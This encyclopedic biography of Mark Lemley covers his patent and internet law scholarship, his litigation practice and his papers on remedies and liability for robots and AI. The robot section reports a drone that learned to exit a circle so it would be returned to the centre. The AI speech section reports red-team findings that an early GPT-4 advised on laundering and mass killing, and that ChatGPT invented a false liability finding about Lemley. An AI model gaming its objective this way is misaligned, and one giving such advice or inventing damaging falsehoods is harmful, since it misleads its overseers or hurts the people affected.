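# Mark Lemley: intellectual property scholar, technology litigator and writer on AI law

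## Education, teaching posts and legal practice

Mark A. Lemley is an American legal scholar who writes about intellectual property, antitrust and internet law. He also spent more than thirty years litigating cases in these fields, often for technology companies. Since 2004 he has taught at Stanford Law School, where he is the William H. Neukom Professor of Law and directs the Program in Law, Science and Technology. According to his Stanford Law School faculty biography, *Mark A. Lemley*, he has written 11 books and 228 articles. Courts have cited them more than 350 times, including 19 citations by the US Supreme Court, and books and academic articles have cited them more than 50,000 times.

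The same biography ranks Lemley as the most-cited scholar in the world in intellectual property law and the third most-cited legal scholar of all time. An older law firm profile, Durie Tangri's *Mark A. Lemley*, gave over 14,000 academic citations and placed him in the top five legal scholars. Lex Lumina (2023) gave more than 40,000 citations and ProMarket's *Mark A. Lemley* gives more than 45,000, but both place him in the top ten. His rank does not rise with the citation totals, which suggests that the profile writers used different lists. Stanford gives no database or method for its figure, so the exact rank deserves little weight. The Supreme Court count is more reliable, since anyone can check it against the published opinions.

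Lemley's publications partly explain why he is cited so often. In 1998 he and John Allison, then a colleague at the University of Texas, published a study of how often patents survive court challenges, and they kept collecting such data for years. Judges and scholars who need these figures cite their work. Lemley also co-wrote a standard textbook, *Intellectual Property in the New Technological Age*, first published in 1997, and a two-volume treatise on intellectual property and antitrust that practicing lawyers use for reference. He taught intellectual property law to federal judges in Federal Judicial Center courses almost every year from 1998 to 2020.

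A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. Copyright protects books, music, software and other expression against copying. A trademark is a name, logo or other sign that lets buyers identify a product's source. Antitrust law, called competition law in most other countries, forbids companies from colluding to rig markets or using monopoly power to shut out rivals. Patents and copyrights give their owners the power to exclude rivals, so antitrust and intellectual property law often conflict. The treatise is about that conflict.

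Fair use is a large exception to US copyright that permits some copying without permission. Courts judge it by four statutory factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. A court that finds someone has broken the law orders a remedy, mainly damages (money) or an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it). Online services can sometimes rely on a safe harbor, a rule that shields them from liability for what their users do, often on conditions such as removing infringing material after a complaint. People who are not parties to a case can address the court in an amicus brief, a written argument that supports one side or neither. A lawyer who is "of counsel" works with a firm but is neither a partner nor an associate, an arrangement that suits professors.

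### Studies and first posts

According to the résumé Lemley updated in June 2026, he earned a bachelor's degree in economics and political science at Stanford in 1988 and a law degree in 1991 at Berkeley, where he graduated first in his class. In 1990, while still a student, he published an article in the *California Law Review* calling a doctrine of patent law economically irrational. In 1992, he published an article on labor unions and antitrust in the same journal with Daralyn Durie, who had attended law school with him and later founded a law firm with him.

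From 1991 to 1992 Lemley clerked for Judge Dorothy W. Nelson of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California and other western states. A clerk helps a judge with research and draft opinions, usually for a year. He then practiced law in Silicon Valley for two years, the first at Brown & Bain and the second at Fish & Richardson. He also lectured at Berkeley in the second year.

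The University of Texas hired Lemley as an assistant professor in 1994, made him a full professor in 1998 and gave him a named chair in 1999. He taught patent and antitrust law there, as well as the newer subjects of computer and internet law, and moderated an email list called CyberProf. He returned to Fish & Richardson as of counsel in 1995, and from then until 2026 he litigated alongside a full-time professorship.

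In 2000 Lemley moved to Berkeley, where he co-directed the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology and received another chair in 2003. He taught at Stanford as a visitor that fall and took a permanent post there in 2004.

### The program at Stanford

Lemley directs the *Stanford Program in Law, Science & Technology* at Stanford Law School, which brings together Stanford's teaching and research on law and technology. The program's stated aims are to train students for practice in the field, raise public and professional understanding, promote informed policy and exchange ideas internationally. In the program's Juelsgaard clinic, students act as lawyers for nonprofits, groups of academics, technology users and the occasional start-up or inventor.

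Another part is a dataset on who brings patent lawsuits. Student researchers went through the roughly 55,000 suits that patent owners filed in US district courts from 2000 to 2015 and classified each plaintiff as a company that makes or sells something or as one of eleven kinds of "non-practicing entity". Non-practicing entities include universities and individual inventors as well as the firms that critics call patent trolls, which use patents mainly to collect license fees. Complaints about trolls are hard to assess without separating them from other patent owners who sell no products.

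Affiliated companies contribute to the program "through sponsorship and program input", according to Stanford Law School's *LST Industry Affiliate Program*. This may be relevant to readers weighing Lemley's views on technology policy.

Alongside the directorship, Lemley ran the program's master's degree, the LLM in Law, Science and Technology, from 2004 to 2015. He has chaired or co-chaired dozens of conferences, including a recurring meeting of intellectual property scholars, a ten-day seminar for Chinese judges in 2007, the robotics law conference We Robot in 2018 and a meeting in April 2026 on fifty years of the Copyright Act. His courses have also moved from patents toward newer technologies. He has taught patent law, trademark law and remedies, as well as intermediary liability (when an online service must answer for what its users do), video game law and a course called The Ethical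 Robot. His June 2026 résumé adds Law & Artificial Intelligence, which Lemley (2026) did not list in March.

### Litigation alongside the professorship

From 2001 to 2009, Lemley was of counsel at Keker & Van Nest in San Francisco. Clients there included Google, Intel, Netflix, Comcast, the biotechnology company Genentech and Grokster, a file-sharing company whose copyright case reached the Supreme Court.

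In 2009 he and four Keker partners, Durie, Ragesh Tangri, Clement Roberts and Ryan Kent, left to start their own firm. It opened as Durie Tangri Lemley Roberts & Kent and soon shortened its name to Durie Tangri. Lemley planned to work there one day a week and stay a full-time professor, according to ABA Journal's *Stanford Law Prof and Four Keker Partners Form New IP Firm*. Stanford Law School's *Keker IP Litigators Branch Out On Their Own* described him at the time as a prolific author of appellate briefs and research papers. Over the next thirteen years, by Lemley's account, the firm's clients included nearly every significant internet company, among them Amazon, Facebook, Google and Twitter.

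Durie Tangri merged into Morrison & Foerster on January 1, 2023. Morrison Foerster (2022) expected 36 lawyers to move, but Lemley did not go with them. "I'm concerned about the number of conflicts and preserving my academic freedom," he said in Reuters' *Durie Tangri co-founder Mark Lemley joins small law firm amid MoFo merger* (2022). A law firm generally may not take a case against one of its clients, and clients dislike it when their lawyers argue in public for rules that would hurt them. These constraints multiply at a firm of 1,000 lawyers, and a professor who publishes frequently and signs briefs in other people's cases would run into them often.

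He instead joined Lex Lumina, a five-lawyer firm made up mostly of law professors, as of counsel on the day the merger took effect. Rhett Millsaps, a New York litigator, started the firm in 2021 with Christopher Sprigman, a professor at New York University, according to Lex Lumina's *Rhett O. Millsaps II*. Lex Lumina's *Mark P. McKenna* lists McKenna as a third co-founder. McKenna teaches at UCLA and had been writing articles on trademark law with Lemley since 2010. By 2025 the firm was calling Lemley a partner in its announcements, though his résumé lists him as "Counsel" for the whole period.

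Lemley's best-known result of those years came in a dispute between General Motors and LKQ, which sells replacement car parts, over a design patent, the kind that protects how a product looks. He argued the appeal before all the judges of the Federal Circuit, the court that hears patent appeals, which rarely sits in full. In May 2024 the judges threw out their long-standing test for deciding whether a design is too obvious to patent and sent the dispute back to a tribunal at the Patent Office, as Lex Lumina reported. In November 2023, Lemley and Millsaps sued defendants in Vietnam on Google's behalf, alleging that they had abused the complaint procedure behind copyright's safe harbor by filing thousands of bogus complaints to get competitors' websites removed from Google's services. Lemley also defended developers of generative AI, including Meta, in copyright suits, and dropped Meta as a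 client in January 2025.

Lemley has worked on more than 100 cases and argued 32 federal appeals, plus one before the California Supreme Court. He has also filed more than 80 amicus briefs, some for companies and some for other academics. In 2004 he wrote one for Intel, IBM, Google, Microsoft and Micron in a case about how to read patents, and in 2006 another for 52 law professors in a case about injunctions. His clients want different things from the law, which complicates the suspicion that his scholarship serves their interests. Genentech depends on strong patents, while Google and Netflix are more often defendants in patent suits. His clients have also included artists, computer scientists and Dykes on Bikes, a women's motorcycle group. Still, he has represented large internet companies more than any other kind of client, and they had a direct stake in many of the questions on which he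 published.

*California Lawyer* magazine named Lemley Attorney of the Year for intellectual property in 2005 and for antitrust in 2015. The IP Hall of Fame inducted him in 2014, as did the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in 2018. In 2024, the American Bar Association gave him its Mark Banner Award for achievement in intellectual property.

### Lex Machina

The company Lex Machina began at Stanford as the IP Clearinghouse, a public-interest project that Lemley set up with George Gregory and Joshua Walker across the law school and the computer science department. Court records in the United States are public, but they are kept in separate case files, so finding a pattern means reading a great many of them. The project was meant to turn records of intellectual property suits into data, so that users could find out who sues whom, in which courts, and how the cases end.

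Lemley studied such questions in his articles from those years. He wrote one with Allison and Walker in 2009 on the most-litigated patents, and another in 2010 titled "Where to File Your Patent Case". The answers had commercial value to anyone choosing a court or deciding whether to settle. As a company, Lex Machina supplied the data to law firms, businesses, courts and policymakers. Lemley sat on its board from 2009 until 2015, and Lexis, the legal information company, bought the business in December 2015.

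### Leaving client work in 2026

Lemley's legal practice ended, or at least paused, in the first half of 2026. His résumé listed the Lex Lumina post as current in March but gave 2026 as its end date in June. According to a first-page note in Lemley and Cooper's law review article *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (2026), Lemley was not working for any clients as of July and had represented defendants in some of the AI copyright cases the article discusses. Neither the résumé nor the note gives a reason for the change. Stanford's biography now describes his legal practice in the past tense.

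Lemley's résumé lists a visiting professorship at the University of Auckland for the fall of 2026. The university's notice for a public lecture on October 14, *Copyright Law and Generative AI*, gave an outdated description of him as a Lex Lumina partner who litigates and advises clients.

Lemley has continued to write to the courts from Stanford. In September 2026 he, Phillip Malone and Nina Srejovic urged the Supreme Court, in *Brief of Amici Curiae 38 Intellectual Property Law Professors*, to hear a challenge to a new Patent Office policy. Congress created a procedure that lets the office review patents it has already granted, and the professors argue that the policy unlawfully excludes most patents from that review. Malone and Srejovic work at the Juelsgaard clinic, and Lemley is listed with them as counsel at the law school's address.

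## Positions on patents, intellectual property and the internet

In the September 2026 brief, Lemley defended the review of patents after the Patent Office grants them. Twenty-five years earlier, he had argued that most of the effort to check patents should come after the grant and go to the few that matter.

### How closely to examine patents

By 2001 critics in universities, industry and the press were blaming the Patent Office for granting too many bad patents, especially on software and internet business methods. Many wanted examiners to spend more time on each application. Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, accepted much of the criticism but rejected that solution. An examiner spent about 18 hours on an application, including the search for "prior art", the earlier inventions and publications that show whether an idea is new. Courts that ruled on a patent's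 validity struck it down 46 percent of the time. But owners took at most 2 percent of patents to court, and Lemley guessed that only about 5 percent were litigated or licensed for royalties. Owners let nearly two-thirds lapse early by ceasing to pay the fees that keep a patent in force. Most of the money spent on more careful examination would therefore go to patents that nobody would ever use. "Rational ignorance" is economists' term for declining to buy information that costs more than it is worth.

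Lemley based his calculation on 275,000 patent applications a year. About 196,900 were new and cost $20,000 each, including lawyers' fees. The other 78,100 continued earlier applications and cost $5,000 each, which brought the total to $4.33 billion. He assumed that doubling examination time to 36 hours would raise the cost of each application by half and reduce the number of applications by a tenth. The total would then be $5.85 billion, an increase of $1.52 billion.

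By comparison, companies spent about $2.1 billion a year on patent lawsuits and $524 million on negotiating licenses. If closer examination stopped a tenth of patents, it would cut those costs by a tenth, or $262 million. The extra work would cost almost six times what it saved. Lemley acknowledged that several of his inputs were guesses, so he tried others. If owners licensed 15 percent of patents, at a higher cost each, the savings rose only to $476 million. If examiners caught every patent that a court would later strike down, the savings reached $1.21 billion, still less than the cost of the extra work.

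This approach relies on lawsuits to catch the bad patents that matter. The economist Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges, a Berkeley law professor who co-wrote the textbook with Lemley, doubted that lawsuits would catch them. The blog post *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004) quotes their article on the "grave imbalance of incentives" between a patent's owner and a challenger. A company that defeats a patent pays its own legal bill, but its competitors benefit too, so it may prefer to settle.

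Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, measured what Lemley had guessed and reached the opposite conclusion. The Patent Office gives examiners less time per application with each promotion. In artificial intelligence, for example, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at a junior grade to 23.4 at a senior one. Frakes and Wasserman used these changes to study the effect of examination time, following examiners through their promotions across 3.9 million applications from 2001 to 2017. As examiners' time shrank, they granted more patents, and more lawsuits followed. The table compares the two estimates of what doubling examination time would do.

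| Effect of doubling examination time | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in patents granted | 10% | 27% |
| Fall in litigation | 10% | 44% |
| Added cost per year | $1.52 billion | $660 million |
| Savings per year | $262 million | $904 million |

The $904 million consists of $491 million from avoided lawsuits, $112 million from avoided challenges at the Patent Office's tribunal and $301 million from lower legal fees for applicants. Without the savings on legal fees, the total would be $603 million, less than the cost. Frakes and Wasserman predicted that examiners with more time would need fewer rounds of argument with each applicant, whereas Lemley had assumed that a more thorough search would give the lawyers more to argue about.

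Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a Stanford colleague who has written several articles with Lemley, reviewed the study for Jotwell. Ouellette called its estimates the most evidence-based so far, but asked whether better examination shortens the argument and whether the office could hire enough good examiners. Neither calculation quantifies the harm invalid patents do by raising prices and obstructing later inventors. Including that harm would strengthen the case for closer examination.

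Lemley (2012) had meanwhile narrowed his account of the problem in *Fixing the Patent Office*, blaming a small number of bad patents on important technologies, which courts presume valid unless a challenger has "clear and convincing evidence" against them. He doubted that money alone would help, because applicants can respond to a rejection by refiling as often as they like. He also noted that senior examiners search less and grant more than junior ones. He suggested heavier workloads as a possible reason, and the promotion data support this explanation.

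Examiners may also be able to recognize some important applications in advance. In *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022), S. Sean Tu and Lemley studied patents that drug companies list with the Food and Drug Administration as covering approved medicines. These patents tend to belong to large patent families, and their applicants often request faster handling and fight rejections instead of narrowing their claims. Giving such applications more examination time would fit Lemley's 2001 reasoning better than giving more time to every application.

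### Patent holdup

Once a company has built a product, changing it to avoid a patent can cost more than the patented feature is worth. Patent holdup is the patent owner's power to charge for that difference. In *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking* (2007), Lemley and the Berkeley economist Carl Shapiro modeled how the threat of an injunction increases that power. Apple, Cisco, Intel, Micron, Microsoft and SAP funded the research. Companies like these stood to gain if courts accepted its conclusions, which Lemley and Shapiro said were their own.

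They began with a benchmark, the royalty that the two sides would agree on if holdup played no part:

benchmark royalty = θ × B × V

Here V is the value the feature adds to each unit over the best alternative. B is the share of the gains from a deal that the patent owner can win by bargaining, and θ is the probability that a court would find the patent valid and infringed. If the feature adds $1 per unit, the two sides bargain equally well and the owner has a 40 percent chance of winning in court, the benchmark is 0.4 × 0.5 × $1, or 20 cents.

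Now suppose that the manufacturer plans to fight in court and redesign the product only if it loses. Its profit margin, M, is $10 per unit. Redesign would cost 20 percent of the feature's total value (C), and an injunction would cost the company 10 percent of its sales over the patent's life (L). The negotiated royalty exceeds the benchmark by:

C + L × (M − V) / V = 0.2 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.1

The manufacturer pays 42 cents per unit instead of 20, an overcharge of 110 percent. Most of the overcharge comes from profits on parts of the product that the patent does not cover. An injunction would stop sales of the whole product, so the manufacturer will pay to protect all of it. On the same figures, a feature would earn its owner 24 cents per unit even if a free alternative were equally good and the benchmark were therefore zero.

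Negotiating before the product exists helps less than one might expect. A company that designs around a doubtful patent gives up the feature even if a court would have thrown the patent out, so it may pay as much to license a doubtful patent as a sound one. If the patent has a 50 percent chance of surviving, that is twice the benchmark.

Holdup gets worse when one product uses many patents and each owner wants a royalty, a problem known as royalty stacking. Lemley and Shapiro pointed to third-generation (3G) mobile phones, whose standards involved thousands of patents. In the 47 court awards they collected, the average royalty was 13.1 percent of the product's price, and even patents on a single component earned 10 percent. Average profit margins across industries were 8.3 percent, so a single award could wipe out the profit on a product. But the sample is small, and they conceded that cases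 that reach a verdict probably involve unusually valuable patents.

They proposed that courts refuse an injunction and set a royalty instead when redesigning the product would cost a lot compared with the feature's value. If redesign was cheap, the court would grant the injunction but delay it while the company changed its product. Companies that had copied the invention would not get this leniency. Patent owners who were losing profits to a competitor would normally keep their right to an injunction.

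A year earlier, the Supreme Court had considered injunctions in *eBay v. MercExchange*. MercExchange had won a patent suit against eBay, and the Federal Circuit followed its general rule that a winning patent owner gets an injunction. In an amicus brief for 52 professors, Lemley argued that the Patent Act leaves the decision to the judge and that automatic injunctions encourage holdup. The Court unanimously rejected the automatic rule. It held that a patent owner must show that it has suffered an irreparable injury, that money would not adequately compensate it, that the balance of hardships favors an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest.

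The Court also rejected the opposite rule, that owners who only license their patents could never get an injunction. Its opinion did not rest on holdup theory. Justice Anthony Kennedy came closer to Lemley's view in a separate opinion for four justices, writing that injunctions could serve as a "bargaining tool to charge exorbitant fees". Trial courts soon began refusing injunctions to some patent owners that made no products, including in cases against Toyota and Microsoft.

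John Golden, a law professor at the University of Texas, criticized the model and the royalty data. He also warned that denying injunctions to patent owners who earn their money from licensing "threatens to distort markets for innovation". Lemley and Shapiro (2007) answered in *Reply* that holdup causes the distortion, because it makes a claim for royalties more lucrative than a claim for lost profits. In their view, damages should compensate owners for their losses.

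Sidak (2008), in *Holdup, Royalty Stacking, and the Presumption of Injunctive Relief for Patent Infringement*, objected that the model ignores the inventor's investment. A court can do harm by granting an injunction that allows holdup, but also by refusing one that inventors need to recover their costs. Sidak imagined a $1 billion project with an even chance of earning $4 billion or nothing, which gives the inventor an expected net gain of $1 billion. An infringer who waits until the technology succeeds and then uses it gains $4 billion, before any damages. Sidak considered the benchmark too low because it leaves out the value of being able to wait.

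This argument is strong against companies that watch others take risks and then copy them, but weaker against companies that developed the feature independently, which are the only cases where Lemley and Shapiro would refuse injunctions. Sidak also claimed that the model gives the patent owner all the bargaining power, but its worked example splits the gains equally, and the percentage overcharge is the same however they are split.

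Royalty stacking has less evidence behind it. Sidak cited a study of 3G phones by Damien Geradin, Anne Layne-Farrar and Jorge Padilla that found no sign of it among more than sixty companies. Hartline and Barblan (2016) likewise reported in *Debunking the Royalty Stacking Theory* that none of the predicted harms had appeared in 3G and 4G phones. The Harvard law professor Einer Elhauge argued in *Do Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking Lead to Systematically Excessive Royalties* that stacking tends to leave royalties at or below the ideal level. Lemley and Shapiro defended the theory again in a 2020 article on antitrust law. Phones were their leading example, so the lack of visible damage there counts against the more alarming version of the theory. But a thriving phone market does not prove that royalties are reasonable, since phones might have been cheaper without them.

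### Free riding and the demand for evidence

The argument about royalties is part of a broader question, which Lemley took up in "Property, Intellectual Property, and Free Riding" (2005), of how much of an invention's value its inventor should receive. Courts and scholars had begun to treat any unpaid use of someone else's creation as free riding that the law should stop. They borrowed the idea from the economics of land. If anyone may graze animals on a field, each farmer has a reason to overuse it, and ownership solves the problem because the owner bears the damage.

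Lemley replied that ideas do not wear out in this way. When someone copies an invention, the inventor can still use it, and the copier benefits too. Economists call this benefit to others a positive externality. Landowners are not paid for every benefit they create. People who plant a front garden cannot bill passers-by for enjoying it, but they plant gardens anyway. Lemley argued that inventors and authors likewise need to earn only enough to make their work worthwhile, given the risk of failure. Stronger rights than that raise prices and hinder people who want to build on earlier work. He concluded that the law should restrict copying only as far as necessary to encourage creation.

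Whether current rights meet that test is an empirical question. In "Faith-Based Intellectual Property" (2015), Lemley concluded that decades of research had not justified them in their present form, though the evidence for patents was better in some industries than in others. He criticized scholars who had responded by defending intellectual property as a moral right, whatever its effects, and called their position faith-based because no evidence could change it. Intellectual property limits what other people may say, make and sell, so in his view its supporters should have to show that it does some good.

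Merges was one of the scholars Lemley had in mind. In *Justifying Intellectual Property* (2011), Merges had agreed that the data could not show that people are better off with the current system. He turned instead to the philosophers John Locke, Immanuel Kant and John Rawls. He argued that people have a claim to what they make through their own work, limited by fairness to everyone else, and that control over it helps them direct their lives.

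Merges replied to Lemley in "Against Utilitarian Fundamentalism" (2016), arguing that judging laws only by their results is itself a moral commitment that no experiment can prove correct. Merges is right, and Lemley's label is unfair to a reasoned moral position. But a legislature cannot work out whether copyright should last 20 years or 100 from a belief that authors deserve something. Evidence about how the length of copyright affects prices and creative work is much more useful for that decision.

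### Internet tools and their users

Lemley's early work on the internet also defended people who build on what others own. In "The End of End-to-End" (2001), he and Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Stanford, explained the design principle behind the internet's growth, which is that the network carries data and the computers at its edges run the applications. This lets anyone launch a new service without the network owner's permission. Lemley and Lessig feared that cable companies would end this freedom by tying broadband connections to their own internet providers, and urged regulators to consider requiring open access. Christopher Yoo, another law professor, later argued that networks with different designs might compete better than networks that all follow one principle.

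Copyright owners found it cheaper to sue one company that made copying easy than to sue millions of users. In "Reducing Digital Copyright Infringement Without Restricting Innovation" (2004), Lemley and Anthony Reese, then a law professor at the University of Texas, warned that such suits also punish lawful users. A court can judge one person's copying on its facts, but shutting down a tool ends its lawful uses along with the unlawful ones. It also discourages investment in new tools whose uses nobody can yet predict.

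They accepted that copyright owners needed an affordable way to enforce their rights. One of their proposals was a fast, cheap procedure for disputes with people who shared files illegally. Lemley had experience with a comparable system, as his résumé lists work as an arbitrator of internet domain name disputes from 1999 to 2001.

The article appeared while Lemley's firm, Keker & Van Nest, was defending Grokster. Grokster and another company, StreamCast, gave away software that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. Film studios, record companies and music publishers sued them. The defendants relied on a 1984 decision in which the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for infringement by users of its video recorders, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. The trial court and the Ninth Circuit ruled for Grokster and StreamCast.

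The copyright owners replied that these companies were nothing like Sony. They presented evidence that about 90 percent of the files available on the networks were copyrighted works. Copying was too widespread to stop by suing individual users, and the companies sold more advertising as it increased. The owners argued that a business that depended on infringement should not escape liability because some people used its software lawfully.

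In June 2005 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the copyright owners. It held that a company that distributes a product is liable for its users' infringement if the company's words or actions show that it aimed to promote that infringement. The justices noted that the defendants had courted former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service that had lost in court, and had not tried to filter out copyrighted files. Grokster shut down in November 2005 and agreed to pay $50 million.

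Lemley's client lost, but the Court left the Sony rule in place. Companies that make general tools and do not encourage infringement kept much of the protection that Lemley and Reese wanted for them. However, a copyright owner can now search a company's emails and advertisements for signs of bad intent, and defending such a case is expensive.

In "Rationalizing Internet Safe Harbors" (2007), Lemley agreed that online services needed protection, since they could not check everything users posted, but found the existing rules inconsistent. Section 230, a 1996 statute, protected services from most liability for other people's content but did not cover intellectual property claims. Copyright's safe harbor protected services that removed material after a complaint, which encouraged them to take down lawful material too. Google's 2023 suit over bogus complaints concerned the same weakness. Some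 other claims had no safe harbor.

Lemley proposed a single rule based on a provision of trademark law that protects innocent publishers. An innocent online service would owe no damages, but a court could still order it to stop carrying unlawful material. This would protect users from careless removals and give victims a remedy that Section 230 often denied them. It would usually be slower for copyright owners, since a complaint can get a film taken down in days and a court order usually takes longer.

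Throughout these writings, Lemley treats the power to exclude others as a drawback that needs a justification, whether it belongs to a patent owner, a film studio or a cable company. He usually looks for that justification in practical results, so his own proposals depend on getting the facts right. His 2001 estimate is the clearest case where later data point the other way.

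## From robots to liability for AI systems

In the debate over patent holdup, Lemley had asked what a court should order once a company has lost its case. In 2018 he asked the same question about robots. He chaired the We Robot conference at Stanford that April, and in July Lemley (2018) released a first version of *Remedies for Robots* as a working paper. His co-author was Bryan Casey, a lecturer at the law school and a fellow at Stanford's center for automotive research. Stanford Law School now lists the law of robotics and AI among the subjects Lemley teaches.

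### What a court can do about a robot

In *Remedies for Robots*, Lemley and Casey (2019) used "robot" to mean any hardware or software that behaves intelligently, including parole algorithms as well as self-driving cars. They asked what the winner of a lawsuit over a robot should get, leaving aside the question of who should win.

Damages are meant to put injured people where they would have been without the wrong. Injunctions are meant to prevent harm, and courts can punish anyone who disobeys them. Disgorgement takes away the wrongdoer's profits, even if the victim lost less. These remedies all assume that the defendant is a person or a company. Damages require a defendant with money. Punishment works on people who fear prison or disgrace, and injunctions also rely on people's common sense about when not to take an order literally.

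A robot has no money, so someone else must pay for the harm it does. But one company may have designed it, another trained it and a third operated it. If the robot learned the harmful behavior on its own, a court may never find out who was at fault.

Lemley and Casey used the example of a red traffic light to show why deterrence is harder still. Many drivers treat a red light as a ban and stop even when nobody is watching, while others treat it as a price and drive through if they are willing to risk the fine. In 1897 the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. used the term "bad man" for a person who cares only about the law's material consequences. Programmers have to either write an absolute rule against entering the intersection on red or give running the light a penalty that the software weighs against the benefits.

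An absolute rule fails when running the light is the only way to escape an oncoming truck. People know that the rule has exceptions, but a programmer would have to list them all. Lemley and Casey therefore expected most robots to use costs, which makes them Holmes's bad man by design. Such a car runs the light whenever:

benefit of going > (chance of a ticket × fine) + (chance of a crash × cost of the crash)

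Suppose the chance of a $500 fine is 1 in 100 and the chance of a $1 million crash is 1 in 100,000. The expected cost is $5 plus $10, or $15. If the software values the time saved at $20, the car will run the light, and so will every other car with the same software in the same situation. A large enough fine would change the result, but only if the programmers included it in the calculation.

Companies may not design their AI systems to account for the harm they cause, and have little reason to if they expect someone else to pay. Many systems are also designed for goals other than making money. A parole algorithm may minimize repeat offenses, for example, and somebody would have to convert a legal penalty into those terms. The penalty must also reflect the chance of getting caught. If the authorities detect one violation in ten, the fine has to be ten times the harm. Punishing the few people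 who are caught so harshly seems unfair, but Lemley and Casey thought that few would object to treating robots this way.

The maker of a self-driving car has to give it an explicit figure for the cost of killing a pedestrian. US government agencies generally value a life at about $6 million to $9 million, but juries have punished companies for making such calculations explicitly. A company that does what economists recommend could therefore pay more in court than one that never considered the question.

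An injunction is less simple than it looks, because software that obeys its code can follow an order literally and still go wrong. Some engineers trained a drone to fly toward the center of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, they switched it off and carried it back inside, so it learned to fly out as a quick way to get back to the middle. Judges, who are not programmers, would have even more trouble foreseeing such shortcuts. Lemley and Casey also briefly cited a well-known thought experiment, in which an AI uses up the world's resources to make paper clips, as another warning about careless instructions.

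This part of the article is now dated. Lemley and Casey assumed that someone would have to translate a court's order into code and that machines lack common sense. Current language models accept instructions in plain English and often recognize exceptions that nobody wrote down, but they do so unreliably, and a judge still could not count on a model to comply.

Lemley and Casey suggested that the law pay less attention to moral guilt and consider compensating victims without proof of fault, or with a different definition of fault. An injured person would then not have to find out which of several companies made the mistake. They also raised the possibility of a "robot death penalty", which would mean permanently taking a dangerous system offline. They recognized that people may want to see a robot punished even if the punishment makes no difference to the robot. They returned to the subject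 in a 2022 handbook chapter, "How to Punish a Robot".

Any special rule for robots also has to say what a robot is. In *You Might Be a Robot*, published in the *Cornell Law Review* in 2020, Casey and Lemley (2019) doubted that a good definition exists. A broad one may cover a person with a smartphone, and a narrow one soon goes out of date. They recommended that laws regulate conduct where possible, whether a person or a machine engages in it. Where the law must single out robots, they preferred that courts decide case by case, using six criteria based on how a system functions. If a written definition is unavoidable, they wanted regulators rather than legislators to draft it, because regulators can revise it more easily. The weakness of deciding case by case is that companies may not know whether a rule applies to them until a court has decided.

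### Section 230 and fault

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Lemley turned to the harm that AI systems can do with words. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Lemley asked who would be liable for that harm under US law. Henderson was finishing degrees in law and computer science at Stanford, where Hashimoto taught computer science.

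The authors concentrated on defamation (false statements that damage a reputation), help with crimes, and speech that leads to death or injury. Most of their examples came from red-teaming, in which researchers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output. OpenAI's testers had found that an early version of GPT-4 would give advice on laundering money, making a dangerous chemical and killing as many people as possible with one dollar. The authors also tested what models would say about them, and ChatGPT 3.5 falsely reported that a court had found Lemley liable for misappropriating trade secrets, a subject he has written about.

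Section 230 covers only information from "another information content provider", so whether it protects an AI company depends on who supplied the words, which depends on the system's design.

| Design | Source of the words | Section 230 protection |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation only | Existing web pages, word for word | Likely, as with search engine excerpts |
| Search and summary | Web pages that the model paraphrases | Uncertain, and weaker if the model adds claims |
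| Basic language model | New text from the model | Unlikely in many cases |
| Model trained on examples from paid contractors | New text, influenced by the company's own material | Doubtful, since the company supplied some of the content |

Even a quotation can lose protection if the system changes its meaning. The paper describes a system that answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting a medical site's list of things not to do.

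The policy consultant Jess Miers argued in 2023 that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT because its output derives from other people's material. But when a model invents a crime that appears in none of its sources, it is hard to say who else provided the information. Courts have also become less willing to apply Section 230. Lemley and his coauthors cited a Pennsylvania ruling that protected TikTok from a lawsuit over a child's death after the app promoted a dangerous "challenge". A federal appeals court revived that suit in 2024, reasoning that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech.

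Even without Section 230, a victim must prove fault. Public figures who sue for defamation have to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, while private individuals generally have to show at least negligence. But a model has no state of mind, and nobody at the company reads each answer before it goes out. Henderson and colleagues thought that a company's knowledge that its model sometimes invents things would probably not be enough. A company that ignored complaints about one particular falsehood would be more likely to be found liable.

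The same obstacle appears when a chatbot helps a criminal. In 1997 an appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but that publisher had admitted it intended to assist murderers. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter had aided a terrorist attack, although the company knew in general that terrorists used its service. Courts have also protected publishers whose careless mistakes caused injury, including the publisher of a mushroom guide that described a deadly species as edible.

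These rules can discourage safety work. Companies improve their models by paying people to write and rate answers, but this may weaken their protection under Section 230 and provide evidence that they knew about a problem. Lemley and his coauthors proposed that when an AI system defames someone, courts should disregard the company's state of mind and hold it liable only if it had not followed standard practices for reducing false statements. The practices required for this safe harbor might include correcting a persistent error after a complaint.

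The safe harbor would give companies a reason to fix their models, but people would get nothing if a careful company's model ruined their reputations. It would also give the AI industry considerable influence over what counts as standard practice. In 2019 Lemley was more willing to compensate victims without proof of fault, but in 2023 he and his co-authors rejected strict liability because it might shut down a promising industry.

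The Constitution is another obstacle. The Supreme Court based the fault requirements for defamation on the First Amendment's protection of free speech, so legislators cannot simply abolish them. Lemley and his co-authors wrote that these limits seem less relevant to machines, which have no state of mind. But they also warned that a company facing broad liability might build a model that says only nice things about people. Protecting speakers from such pressure is one of the main reasons for the fault requirements.

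### Whether AI output is protected speech

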